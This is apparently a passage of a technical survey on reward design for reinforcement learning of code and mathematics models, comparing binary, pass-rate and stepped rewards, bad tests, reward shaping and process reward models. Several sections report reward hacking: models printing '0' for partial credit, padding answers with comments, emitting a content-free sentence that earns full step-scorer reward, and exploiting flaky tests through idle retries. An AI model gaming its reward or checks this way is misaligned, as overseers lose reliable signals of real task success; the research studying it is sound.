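| Pass rate | 0.975 | 0.900 | 0.925 |
| RobustTests | 0.0975 | 0.0900 | 0.0925 |
| RLTF | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| *MiMo*, strict | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *MiMo*, soft | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| RefineRL, bad test last | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| RefineRL, bad test first | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
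| VeRPO | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| CodeLift | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

When tests have unequal weights, the earlier condition for ranking a correct program above a wrong one applies to total weight instead of the number of tests. The valid tests that the wrong program fails must together weigh more than the bad tests it passes.

VeRPO violates this condition here. It gives the bad test a weight of 0.66 because only one program in eight passes it and no other test has a similar pass rate. The three hard tests share a weight of 0.46. The wrong program that passes the bad test therefore gets an advantage of +0.41, about twice the +0.21 that each correct program gets. CodeLift treats the three hard tests as a single group with the same weight as the bad test, so the wrong program ties with the correct ones.

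Under *MiMo*'s strict scheme, a wrong program can't earn points by passing the bad test alone, because it would also have to pass the hard tests. However, no program can earn the points for that level, and all the rewards in this group are equal. The scheme still separates these programs from any that fail an easy test. The bad test does more harm if it falls in the easiest level, because correct programs then earn nothing. This could happen if most programs make the same mistake as the reference solution. Under RefineRL's rule, a correct program can earn 0.95 or zero, depending on where the suite lists the bad test.

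If no program passes the bad test, no program receives its weight. In this example, VeRPO raises that weight to about 0.99, and correct programs get 0.61 while wrong ones get 0.14. The gap of 0.47 is about a third of what it would be without the bad test, because correct programs would then also get 0.95 for a full pass. That is still a much stronger signal than the stepped reward gives without division by the standard deviation. CodeLift also keeps a third of the gap, because its weights must add up to 1 and the bad test has two thirds of the total.

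Density weighting handles clusters of bad tests better than the pass rate does, because under the pass rate a cluster's influence grows with the number of tests in it. If a misread constraint makes ten tests wrong in the same way, the same programs tend to pass all ten, and VeRPO gives the ten together hardly more weight than a single test.

But the problem may get worse during training, because a bad test keeps its weight for as long as most programs fail it, while a sound hard test loses weight once the model learns to pass it. We can't tell much from the experiments about how often this matters, because nobody deliberately added bad tests to them. Wang and colleagues trained on 7,436 verified problems, where bad tests were probably less common than in raw data.

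### Changing the reward during training

A trainer can also use partial credit only at the start, when full passes are too rare to learn from, and then switch to binary reward. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* on puzzles adapted from the game Manufactoria, in which players build a machine that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming notation for the puzzles so that the model could not have seen solutions before.

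Sun and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, so it learned nothing from binary reward. Rewarding the pass rate helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing all tests. They then switched this partly trained model to binary reward. The share of programs passing all tests stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

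The warm-up seems to have worked by making a full pass rare instead of practically impossible. Once a few programs passed, binary reward could reinforce them. The warm-up also made learning faster and steadier on a family of puzzles that the model could occasionally solve from the start. It failed on a harder family, where the test pass rate rose a little and levelled off, and no program ever passed all the tests.

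This kind of schedule protects against bad tests only during the warm-up. After the switch, a problem stops contributing to training if it has a test that every correct program fails. The method suits hard problems with sound tests.

Other schedules reward the stages of the older ladders in turn. *DHRCL* (2026) rewards valid syntax first, then successful execution, and finally both the share of tests passed and structural similarity between programs.

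Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)*, reversed the usual order by training a 1.3-billion-parameter model with binary reward first and then giving partial credit for valid syntax, running without a crash and producing output. On 100 problems, 63% of its programs had valid syntax, compared with 27% when the model trained with partial credit from the beginning. Only 9% passed any test, so the experiment is better evidence about writing valid code than about solving problems. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) provides even weaker evidence from a similar pilot, in which only the model trained with partial credit passed any test, and it did so on one prompt out of 20.

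## Why passing more tests can fail to bring a correct program closer

Partial credit helps only if programs that pass more tests are closer to being correct. Li and colleagues examined this assumption by training some models with pass-rate reward and others with binary reward, under otherwise identical conditions, and measuring how the updates changed the models.

### Faster at first, but no better at the end

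Three models were trained on 3,521 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reason at length before answering, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not. Each run lasted 768 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. All three models were trained with GRPO, and the DeepSeek model also with RLOO. Each batch of programs was used for one update, and there was no KL penalty. The table gives the results on 403 test problems, in percent.

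| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, pass-rate reward gave the DeepSeek model a clear early lead that disappeared later in training. The lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies the differences between failed programs while full passes are rare. The stepped reward relies on the same amplification when a bad test prevents full passes.

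By the end, pass@1 was nearly the same under both rewards for two of the models, and 2.2 points lower under pass-rate reward for Qwen3-4B. With 16 answers to each of 403 problems, that gap is too large to come from randomness in the answers alone. But the paper gives only one score per setting, and scores also vary between training runs. When Plesner and colleagues repeated a clean run four times with different seeds, the final validation rewards had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so a 2.2-point gap between two single runs is not unusual.

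The loss in pass@16 is more consistent, at 1.7 to 2.3 points in all four comparisons, but these comparisons are not independent because they share the same test problems. With GRPO, the DeepSeek model solved 15 test problems only after binary training and 8 only after pass-rate training. If each of those 23 problems were equally likely to fall in either group, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five.

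The results on the training problems are stronger evidence against partial credit. The two DeepSeek models had the same outcome on 97% of them, including 774 that neither solved. One model alone solved 52 problems, and the other alone solved 45. The denser reward therefore did not let the model solve noticeably more hard problems.

Li and colleagues also tried two variants with the DeepSeek model and GRPO. One gave harder tests more weight, using difficulty estimates from three models, including the one being trained, and reached 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16. The other used the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 steps and binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as with binary reward throughout.

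The same kind of schedule had been decisive for Sun and colleagues on the Manufactoria puzzles, but their model had never solved a puzzle in that family before training. Their 742 training puzzles were also closely related. Each asked for a machine that detects a particular colour pattern, so progress on one could carry over to the others. Li and colleagues' problems were far more varied, and their DeepSeek model could solve about three quarters of the training problems after binary training alone, which left less for a warm-up to add.

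### Where the updates lead

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that the pass rate was not much denser than binary reward. This could happen if all of a problem's tests caught the same mistakes, because programs would then pass either nearly all of them or nearly none. But among groups with at least two different rewards, 77.5% had three or more.

They then tested whether this extra signal made correct programs more likely. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and selected problems for which none of the 16 programs passed every test. The much stronger model DeepSeek-R1 supplied a reference solution that did, which left 392 problems. For each problem, they made one small GRPO update using only the model's own programs, and measured

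Δ = log probability of the reference after the update − log probability before it.

A positive Δ means that the update made the reference solution more likely. For a small step, Δ is proportional to

A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + … + A₁₆s₁₆,

where Aᵢ is the advantage of program i, and sᵢ is how much reinforcing that program would raise the log probability of the reference. The advantages add up to zero, so this sum is 16 times the covariance between A and s. If reinforcing any of the 16 programs would help equally, the benefits cancel out. The update helps only if the programs with higher pass rates are also the ones that are more useful to reinforce.

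On average, Δ was close to zero. For comparison, Li and colleagues added a reworded version of the reference to each group and gave it a reward of 1. The update then made the reference clearly more likely under both pass-rate and binary reward. This increase is expected, because a reworded copy resembles the original.

When no program passes every test, binary reward makes no update, so a Δ near zero means that partial credit gained little over binary reward, not that it did worse. The measurement also covers only one step and one solution, written by a different model, so an update could make another correct program more likely without affecting this one. Even so, the result fits the training results, in which partial credit made little lasting difference.

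When Li and colleagues repeated the measurement one program at a time on 20 of the problems, they found that programs in the same group often pushed in opposite directions. To find out why, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the reference. They counted a program as helpful if it used essentially the right approach and needed only a small repair, and as harmful if it used a different algorithm, was too slow, or relied on a shortcut that happened to work on many tests.

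Of the 392 problems, 318 had both helpful and harmful programs. On 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. On 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage and at least one helpful program had a negative one, so training made a poor approach more likely and a nearly correct program less likely.

One problem is to compute, for each cell in a grid of whole numbers, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. Taking the product of the whole grid modulo 12,345 and dividing by the number in each cell doesn't work, because 12,345 is 3 × 5 × 823 and division by a multiple of any of these factors is undefined. One program avoided this difficulty by keeping the full product as an enormous integer. Its answers were right and it passed 84% of the tests, but it ran out of time on large grids. Another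 program was closer to the reference solution but had a logic error and passed fewer tests. The first program therefore got a higher pass-rate reward, although no small repair would make it fast enough.

The 57.4% figure depends heavily on the judge. It fell to between 21.5% and 26.6% with GPT-5.4, depending on the prompt, and to 21.7% with DeepSeek-R1 and a stricter definition of "harmful". A problem also counts toward this figure even if only one pair among its 16 programs conflicts. The 36.5% figure varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4% across all the judges and prompts. But it also means that in nearly two thirds of the mixed groups, the best helpful program passed at least as many tests as the best harmful one. The pass rate therefore gives some information about which programs are worth reinforcing, but it often ranks them wrongly.

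### Groups that already contain a correct program

The gradient measurements leave out groups in which a program passes every test. Pass-rate reward can do more harm in these groups because binary reward already provides a good signal. Suppose one program in a group of eight passes every test, three slow programs pass 90%, and the other four pass 30%. Under binary reward, GRPO gives the correct program an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38. Under pass-rate reward, the correct program gets +1.23, each slow program gets +0.92, and each of the other four gets −1.00. The three slow programs together receive more than twice as much positive advantage as the correct one.

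Reinforcing a slow approach may be one reason for the lower pass@16. On a problem that the model solves only occasionally, it can make correct solutions too rare to appear in 16 attempts. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the recovery of pass@16 in the run that switched to binary reward.

The pass rate is the average of many binary rewards, one for each test, so a model can raise it without passing all the tests at once. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a similar result for credit that rises in steps as a program meets higher thresholds of test coverage. That reward, which equals the average of the binary rewards for the individual thresholds, gave a smoother signal but no better final solve rate than the corresponding binary baseline.

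### Which policy each reward prefers

Comparing two policies on one problem shows how partial credit changes the objective. Policy A solves the problem half of the time and otherwise passes no tests. Policy B always passes 80% of the tests but never solves the problem. Policy A is more useful because two attempts give it a 75% chance of a solution. The table shows the average reward for each policy, first with 40 sound tests and then with one of them replaced by a bad test that every correct program fails. It assumes that the bad test is among the eight that Policy B fails.

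| Reward | A, sound suite | B, sound suite | A, one bad test | B, one bad test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Stepped | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.001 | 0.08 |

With a sound suite, the pass-rate reward favors B, while the stepped RobustTests reward strongly favors A because it jumps to 1.1 for a full pass. This is an advantage over the plain pass rate, and Li and colleagues did not test a reward with such a jump.

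With one bad test, no correct program can reach the jump in reward. A's successes receive 0.0975 each and its failures −0.1, so its average reward is about zero, and B's is higher. The stepped reward therefore fails to protect against partial solutions on the problems it is supposed to compensate for.

A must succeed often enough for its expected reward to exceed B's. If A succeeds with probability p, its expected stepped reward with a sound suite is 1.1p − 0.1(1 − p), which exceeds B's 0.08 when p is above 15%. With the bad test, A's expected reward is 0.0975p − 0.1(1 − p), and p must be above 91%. Under the plain pass rate, p must be above 80% with the sound suite and 82% with the bad test. On a problem with a bad test, the stepped reward therefore favours the safe partial solution even more than the pass rate does, because it gives −0.1 for passing nothing. Without that penalty, its threshold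 would also be 82%.

GRPO compares individual programs rather than policies, and a correct program that passes 39 tests still ranks above one that passes 32. But the model has to choose an approach before it is clear whether the program will work. In a group of eight, four programs might use a slow method that passes 32 tests, while four attempt a faster algorithm. Two of the fast programs are correct, and two have a bug that makes them fail every test. With one bad test in the suite, the stepped reward gives the correct programs an advantage of +0.72, the slow ones +0.50 and the broken ones −1.73. The fast programs average −0.50, so training discourages the part of the answer where the model commits to the faster algorithm. With a sound suite, the fast programs average +0.44 and the slow ones −0.44.

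The model may still keep the fast algorithm, because the same updates favour correct versions of it over broken ones and may raise its success rate above 91% before the model abandons it. Many broken programs also pass a few tests, so failure loses less reward. If broken programs passed 20 of the 40 tests and earned 0.05 each, the fast algorithm would need to succeed only about 63% of the time.

The programs that printed "0" in *Agnostics* are an extreme version of policy B. Training with partial credit damaged real ability so much that the models trained this way on Lua scored lower on Lua problems than a sister model trained on Fortran.

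### Bad tests gather where full passes are missing

How much this matters depends on how many unsolved problems have bad tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured this for SWE-Gym, a collection of bug-fixing tasks from real Python repositories. They used two families of language models to judge whether each check in the tests demanded something the bug report did not ask for, and counted an error only if the tests rejected an alternative fix that followed the report.

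In a sample of 512 training tasks, they found a faulty test in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, but in only 20% of those it sometimes solved. Counting only verdicts that both model families confirmed, the figures were 68% and 13%. In this collection, a task that looks too hard is more likely than not to have a faulty test.

Under binary reward, faulty tasks that the model never solves have little effect on training. They made up 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of those that produced an update, while faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved accounted for another 19.5%. Partial credit would bring many more of the never-solved tasks into training. In one such task, a test required a second function that the bug report never mentioned. Of 40 patches written during training, 30 did what was requested in the report but got no reward. Partial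 credit could have ranked these above patches that also failed other tests. But on tasks that are too hard for the model, all the patches are wrong, and partial credit would reinforce whichever break the least. These results do not apply directly to contest problems, whose statements usually specify the required output completely.

### Why some studies favour partial credit

Other teams have compared pass-rate and binary rewards on contest problems, with mixed results. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, found that pass-rate reward made training faster and cut discarded data to about a third. But after 250 steps, the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than with binary reward, and its answers had grown in length more slowly. In VeRPO's experiments, the raw pass rate alone also did worse than binary reward.

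*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports better results with partial credit. Its model scored 61.0 on version 5 of LiveCodeBench with pass-rate reward and 59.2 with binary reward, a difference of about five of the benchmark's 279 problems. The paper also cites higher average rewards during training, but this is weak evidence because a program's pass rate is never lower than its binary reward. Both runs started from a model already partway through reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that partial credit helps when full passes are rare.

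Partial credit also did better in the RobustTests ablation, by about a point or less. But that ablation used the stepped reward, which avoids most of the harm that the plain pass rate can do in groups with a full pass, so the two sets of results would be compatible even if they were exact. Most of the differences are also about as large as the variation between runs, so chance may explain much of the disagreement.

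The quality of the tests is another likely reason. Three quarters of Li and colleagues' training problems came from LeetCodeDataset, whose tests had been checked by running known solutions. They mention no such check for the LiveCodeBench problems. They also set each time limit at three times the known solution's running time, with a minimum of ten seconds. Few correct programs would have failed because of a wrong expected output or a tight limit, so there were few false negatives for partial credit to offset. The generous limits may also have raised the pass rates of slow programs, making the pass rate a worse guide to how close a program was to being correct.

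The RobustTests suites of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, still contained many invalid tests, which left more errors for partial credit to offset. The comparison is not strong evidence, since the two teams also used different rewards, models and problems.

Some test suites are so noisy that binary reward would hardly work. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models entirely on synthetic problems, with expected outputs chosen by a vote among model-written solutions. On existing problems, voting among eight solutions gave the right output 94.7% of the time. If errors at that rate were independent, a correct program would pass all 40 tests in a suite only 11% of the time, but its average pass rate would still be 94.7%. Training with the pass rate as the reward raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench from 64.2% to 67.5%. The study shows that pass-rate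 reward can work with such tests, but it had no run with binary reward to compare against. Wu and colleagues also warn that the vote can choose a wrong output when the voting models share a mistake. Programs with the same mistake then pass the bad tests and correct ones fail them, which partial credit cannot fix.

Repository tasks offer a clearer test of whether an unbalanced pass rate is the main problem. Xu and colleagues tried a version that separates the share f of requested changes that work from the share e of existing behaviour that survives, as measured by the tests for each. The reward is their harmonic mean,

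2fe / (f + e),

which is zero for a patch that changes nothing useful, however many old tests it passes. Training no longer collapsed as it had with the raw pass rate. But compared with binary reward, the model scored 0.18 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and only 0.38 points higher on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Removing the worst imbalance made partial credit safe without making it clearly useful.

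### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the number of bad tests while comparing reward rules. Plesner and colleagues used only pass-rate reward, Rad and colleagues used only binary reward, and both teams planted random errors. Egashira and colleagues planted recurring errors, but in arithmetic, and they name code generation as an important next step.

A direct experiment would start with problems whose tests are as reliable as possible. Researchers would corrupt a known share of the tests before training, perhaps 0%, 1%, 3% or 10%, and leave those errors in place throughout. They would then train the same model separately with binary, pass-rate and stepped rewards, and score each resulting model with the original tests. Each suite would need several dozen tests, because with MBPP's usual three, a single bad test is a third of the suite.

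The kind of error matters as much as the rate. Some bad tests should have an expected output that no program is likely to produce, and others should take theirs from a plausible buggy program, so that wrong programs pass them. Some runs should spread the bad tests evenly across problems, and others should concentrate the same number in a few problems. Any filtering by difficulty should use the original tests, because filtering with the corrupted ones would remove many of the problems the experiment is meant to study.

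If Li and colleagues' results hold, the plain pass rate should be no better than binary reward when all the tests are sound. If 1% of tests were bad and spread evenly over suites of 40, about a third of the problems would have at least one bad test. Binary reward would give no useful signal on those problems if correct programs always fail the bad tests. The experiment would show at what error rate this loss outweighs the harm from reinforcing wrong programs. It should also measure the share of correct programs separately on the corrupted problems, where the stepped reward could lead the model either to correct solutions or only to safe partial ones.

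An 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference takes about seven runs per setting, assuming the standard deviation between runs is 1.3 points, as in Plesner and colleagues' clean runs. Testing three rewards at four error rates would therefore take 84 runs, or about 5,400 GPU-hours if each run takes 64 GPU-hours, as theirs did. Detecting a one-point difference, which is closer to the gains reported for the stepped reward, would take about 27 runs per setting.

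## Rewards for individual steps and turns

The rewards described so far are based on the finished program, and they can give a safe partial solution a higher expected reward than a risky attempt at a full one. Trainers can also reward intermediate steps, such as each revision in a series of attempts or each line as the model writes it. This gives the training algorithm more feedback but also gives the model more ways to earn reward without solving the problem.

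### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which intermediate rewards are safe, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their setting is a sequence of states, such as a problem together with all the programs written for it so far. Let Φ(s) be any score of state s. A move from state s to state s′ earns the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

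where γ is the discount factor, the present value of one unit of reward received a step later. The theorem is that adding this bonus to the original reward never changes which policy is best, however poor the score Φ is. Researchers call Φ a potential and the method potential-based reward shaping.

The proof adds up the discounted bonuses over n steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

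Every potential between the first and the last appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these potentials cancel. The starting potential is the same for every policy, since the policy does not choose the problem. The final state's potential must not depend on the policy either, so it is usually set to zero.

Suppose a model gets three attempts at a problem, Φ is the pass rate of its latest program (0 before the first attempt), and γ is 1. If the programs pass 50%, 80% and 70% of the tests, the bonuses are +0.50, +0.30 and −0.10, which add up to 0.70. The final state must have a potential of zero, so the model receives −0.70 when the episode ends, and the total is 0. If the trainer leaves out that last term, the bonuses add up to the final program's pass rate, which brings back all the drawbacks of the plain pass-rate reward.

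A shaping bonus that sums to zero over an episode can still help an algorithm that evaluates each attempt before the episode ends, as proximal policy optimization does with its learned estimate of future reward. It makes no difference to an algorithm that compares whole episodes, such as GRPO. If eight episodes all end without a full pass, each has a total reward of zero with or without the bonus, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. This safe form of shaping therefore can't recover the signal that a bad test destroys, and partial credit recovers it only by changing the objective.

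*Bridging Online and Offline RL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces COBALT, a method that rewards gains in pass rate without the theorem's guarantee. COBALT records up to three attempts per problem from a reference model, cuts each record after every attempt, and trains the model to write only the next program. The reward is the sum of the new program's pass rate, a term for its rise or fall relative to earlier programs, and a term for format. All the programs in a group continue the same record. If the second term is a plain difference, the earlier pass rate is constant across the group and drops out of the advantages, so the term ranks programs exactly as the pass rate does. COBALT raised Qwen3-8B's score after repeated attempts at LiveCodeBench problems from 32.3% to 38.5%, but this measures the effect of the whole method, not of this term alone.

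The theorem still holds when test errors persist, because the pass rate is still a fixed score of the state and the theorem allows any such score. But it preserves the best policy under the existing suite, including its errors. If only programs that copy a bug in the reference solution can pass, writing that bug remains the best policy.

Bad tests can also mislead a model when it revises its program after seeing a failed test. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests in each of 184 problems, so that no correct program could pass either test. All six models they tried, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had fewer correct programs after revising than on the first attempt. A Qwen3-8B model trained with COBALT fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. Training had made the problem worse, since the researchers counted 855 revisions that accommodated a wrong test in the trained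 model, compared with 229 in the original.

They then added examples with wrong feedback to the training data. The count fell to 85, and accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the attempts. They did not alter the hidden tests that determined the reward, so the model could learn that following a wrong test did not earn reward. If the hidden tests had contained the same errors, the model would have been rewarded for following them.

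### Paying only for gains

If trainers reward gains without penalizing losses, the step rewards no longer add up to the difference between the final and initial scores. A model can then repeatedly break a working program, repair it, and collect the reward for the repair. Ng and colleagues describe a simulated bicycle rider that was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalized for moving away, and learned to ride in circles. Trainers may still be tempted to leave losses unpenalized, since a revision that breaks something can be a useful experiment.

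With flaky tests, the model does not even have to break anything. Suppose that each measured pass rate is the true one plus independent normal noise with standard deviation s, and that the model submits the same program again. The difference between two readings has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √2 × s. Paying only for gains means paying the positive part of this difference, and the positive part of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ averages σ/√(2π). Each idle retry therefore earns

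√2 × s / √(2π) = s/√π ≈ 0.56 s

on average. With s = 0.05, or five percentage points, 20 idle retries earn about 0.56, as much as a revision that fixes more than half of the suite.

If the trainer also deducts reward when the score falls, an idle retry receives zero reward on average. Rewarding a program only when it beats the best reading so far also helps. The expected total over 20 retries is then the expected maximum of 21 readings, about 1.9 s, which is 0.09 in the example. The trainer can also store the first result and reuse it whenever the model submits an identical program. This makes the random error persistent, which is harmless here, but a model could get a new reading by changing a comment.

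### Scoring a program line by line

A pass rate requires a complete program. To reward individual lines, a trainer needs a prediction of how an unfinished program will turn out. A process reward model, which is a learned model that scores the steps of an answer rather than only its result, provides this prediction. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) built an early one for code in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*.

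The researchers used unit tests to label the reward model's training data. Given the first few lines of a program, the policy wrote up to 20 completions. If any of them passed every test, those lines were labeled +1, and otherwise −1. The researchers assumed that once the opening lines can't lead to a correct program, adding more lines won't change that, so a binary search could find the first line where this happens. For a 30-line program, this means checking at most five beginnings instead of 30.

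The labels contain errors. If the policy can complete a sound beginning correctly only 5% of the time, there is a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance that all 20 completions fail and the label is wrong. If a bad test fails every correct program, every beginning on that problem is labelled −1, including the beginnings of correct solutions.

Dai and colleagues got their best results by training the scorer only on programs that failed at first but had a beginning the policy could complete into a passing program. This selection also removes every problem with a test that no correct program passes, though they chose it for other reasons. When they trained the scorer on all the data, the policy scored 26.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 28.2% without a scorer, but it still did better than without one on their in-house benchmark.

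The reward for a program was its binary reward plus the line scores, which were multiplied by 0.25 if the program failed and by 0.025 if it passed. The policy learned to write more lines, because every line with a positive score added to the total. By the theorem, this was possible because the reward at each line was the score itself, not the change in the score. When the total was replaced with an average over lines, the policy added comments, since a correct comment is much easier to write than correct code.

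The researchers responded by labelling comments 0, but under their formula, comments can still raise a failing program's average. If ten lines average −0.4, adding ten comments labelled 0 raises the average to −0.2.

With these repairs, the line scores raised the LiveCodeBench result from 28.2% to 28.9%. Also initializing PPO's estimate of future reward from the scorer raised it to 29.8%, a total gain of about ten problems out of 612. On the in-house benchmark, the same two steps raised the score from 31.8% to 32.3% and then to 35.8%.

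### How policies exploit a step scorer

In later experiments in mathematics, replacing the verifier with a step scorer greatly lowered a small model's accuracy but barely changed a larger model's. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition problems and used the product of a scorer's step scores as the reward for each answer. The resulting model solved 31.16% of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, compared with 71.11% for the same model trained with an ordinary answer check. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the two rewards gave almost the same result, 92.00% and 92.33%.

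In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, using only step scores as the reward. With a scorer from the company Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the scorer Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only a sentence saying it would proceed step by step. This earned full reward because the scorer checks for the first wrong step, and a sentence without any mathematics contains none.

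AIME is too hard for this model, so low accuracy alone does not prove exploitation. In the VeriGate experiments, the model solved no AIME problems even after training with a sound answer check. The better evidence is that reward rose without any rise in accuracy, and that rewording the trained model's answers lowered their score. On problems from the following year, Tiwari and colleagues found that the untrained model's answers scored 0.246 with the Skywork scorer and the trained model's scored 0.641. When they rephrased the trained model's answers without changing the mathematics, the score dropped to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

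A scorer's resistance to direct attack did not predict how well it would hold up in training. The researchers searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They raised the average score from the smaller Skywork model from 0.237 to 0.954, but found no string that raised the average score from the Qwen scorer. In training, however, the policy exploited the Qwen scorer faster and more completely. Gupta and Joshi also cite work in which a scorer trained beforehand became less accurate as the policy changed. Dai and colleagues had tried to prevent this by taking their training data from four stages of an earlier run.

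### Using step scores only when every rollout fails

Agrawal and colleagues propose VeriGate, which uses step scores to determine the update only when the verifier rejects every answer in a group and so gives no signal. If the verifier accepts some answers and rejects others, the group gets the ordinary GRPO advantages. If it accepts every answer, there is no update.

Each step is then worth the sum of its own score and those of all later steps in the same answer:

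cᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ + rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … , up to the last step,

where rᵢⱼ is the score of step j in answer i. The advantage of a step is its c minus the mean of c over all steps in the group, divided by the standard deviation. A step thus gets credit for what it leads to, and different parts of an answer can move in different directions.

The table gives pass@1 in percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and two sets of contest problems.

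| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 71.11 | 39.80 | 15.10 |
| Product of step scores, in every group | 31.16 | 14.20 | 3.61 |
| Product of step scores, only if all answers fail | 71.00 | 39.60 | 25.30 |
| VeriGate's step advantages, in every group | 67.7 | 34.00 | 7.23 |
| VeriGate | 72.10 | 41.60 | 27.71 |

Most of the improvement comes from the restriction, which brings the crude product of step scores from 31.16% back to 71.00% on GSM8K. VeriGate's more refined advantages add between one and three points. The paper's headline gains over the answer check, about 20% for this model and 12% for the larger one, are averages of relative improvements on six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively.

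The scorer still has plenty of influence under this restriction, because the smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the training problems at the start of training. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every c in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, has no effect. But the proof does not cover changes to a single answer, such as extra steps. If one answer has four steps and another has eight, all scored 0.5, then c falls from 2 to 0.5 in the short answer and from 4 to 0.5 in the long one. The average advantage is therefore −0.61 for the short answer and +0.30 for the long one. This incentive led to padding in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

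For code, VeriGate would respond very differently to the two kinds of verifier error. If a bad test makes every correct program fail, the whole group gets zero and training uses the step scores instead, which is the best possible outcome if the scorer recognises correct code. But on an ordinary hard problem, training returns to the test results as soon as one program passes. With the bad test, no program ever passes, so the policy can keep exploiting the scorer's weaknesses on that problem until training ends.

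A false positive has the opposite effect. If the tests accept one wrong program and reject the other seven, the group counts as mixed, so the scorer is not used and the update makes the wrong program more likely. Gupta and Joshi note that such checks do not correct the outcome verifier's errors. All of VeriGate's experiments were in mathematics, and a scorer for code would probably learn from test verdicts and inherit some of their errors.

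### Keeping the scores within the verifier's verdict

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, use a learned score in every group but limit how much it can change the reward. Their method, HERO, has a reward model score each whole answer rather than its steps. It then rescales the scores separately among the answers that the verifier rejects and those that it accepts. If u is an answer's position between the lowest score in its set (u = 0) and the highest (u = 1), the reward is

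−α + 2αu for a rejected answer, and (1 − β) + 2βu for an accepted one.

With α = β = 0.05, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. As long as α + β is below 1, every accepted answer gets a higher reward than every rejected one.

They wanted a second check because rule-based checkers can reject correct answers (false negatives). On 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically, three rule-based checkers accepted only 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of correct answers, though they rarely accepted a wrong one. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 91.7% of correct answers, but only 67.7% of the answers it accepted were correct.

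After initial fine-tuning, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time. The table gives its average accuracy, in percent, on four benchmarks whose answers are easy to check.

| Training problems | Rule checker only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Hard to check | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |

The model scored 48.2% before reinforcement learning, so training on the hard-to-check problems with the rule checker alone did not improve its score. This case is the most like a code dataset with many false negatives, and most of HERO's advantage here seems to come from the reward model, which did nearly as well alone. The 55.1 is uncertain, however, because the paper lists identical scores on all four benchmarks for a reward-model run on different data, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

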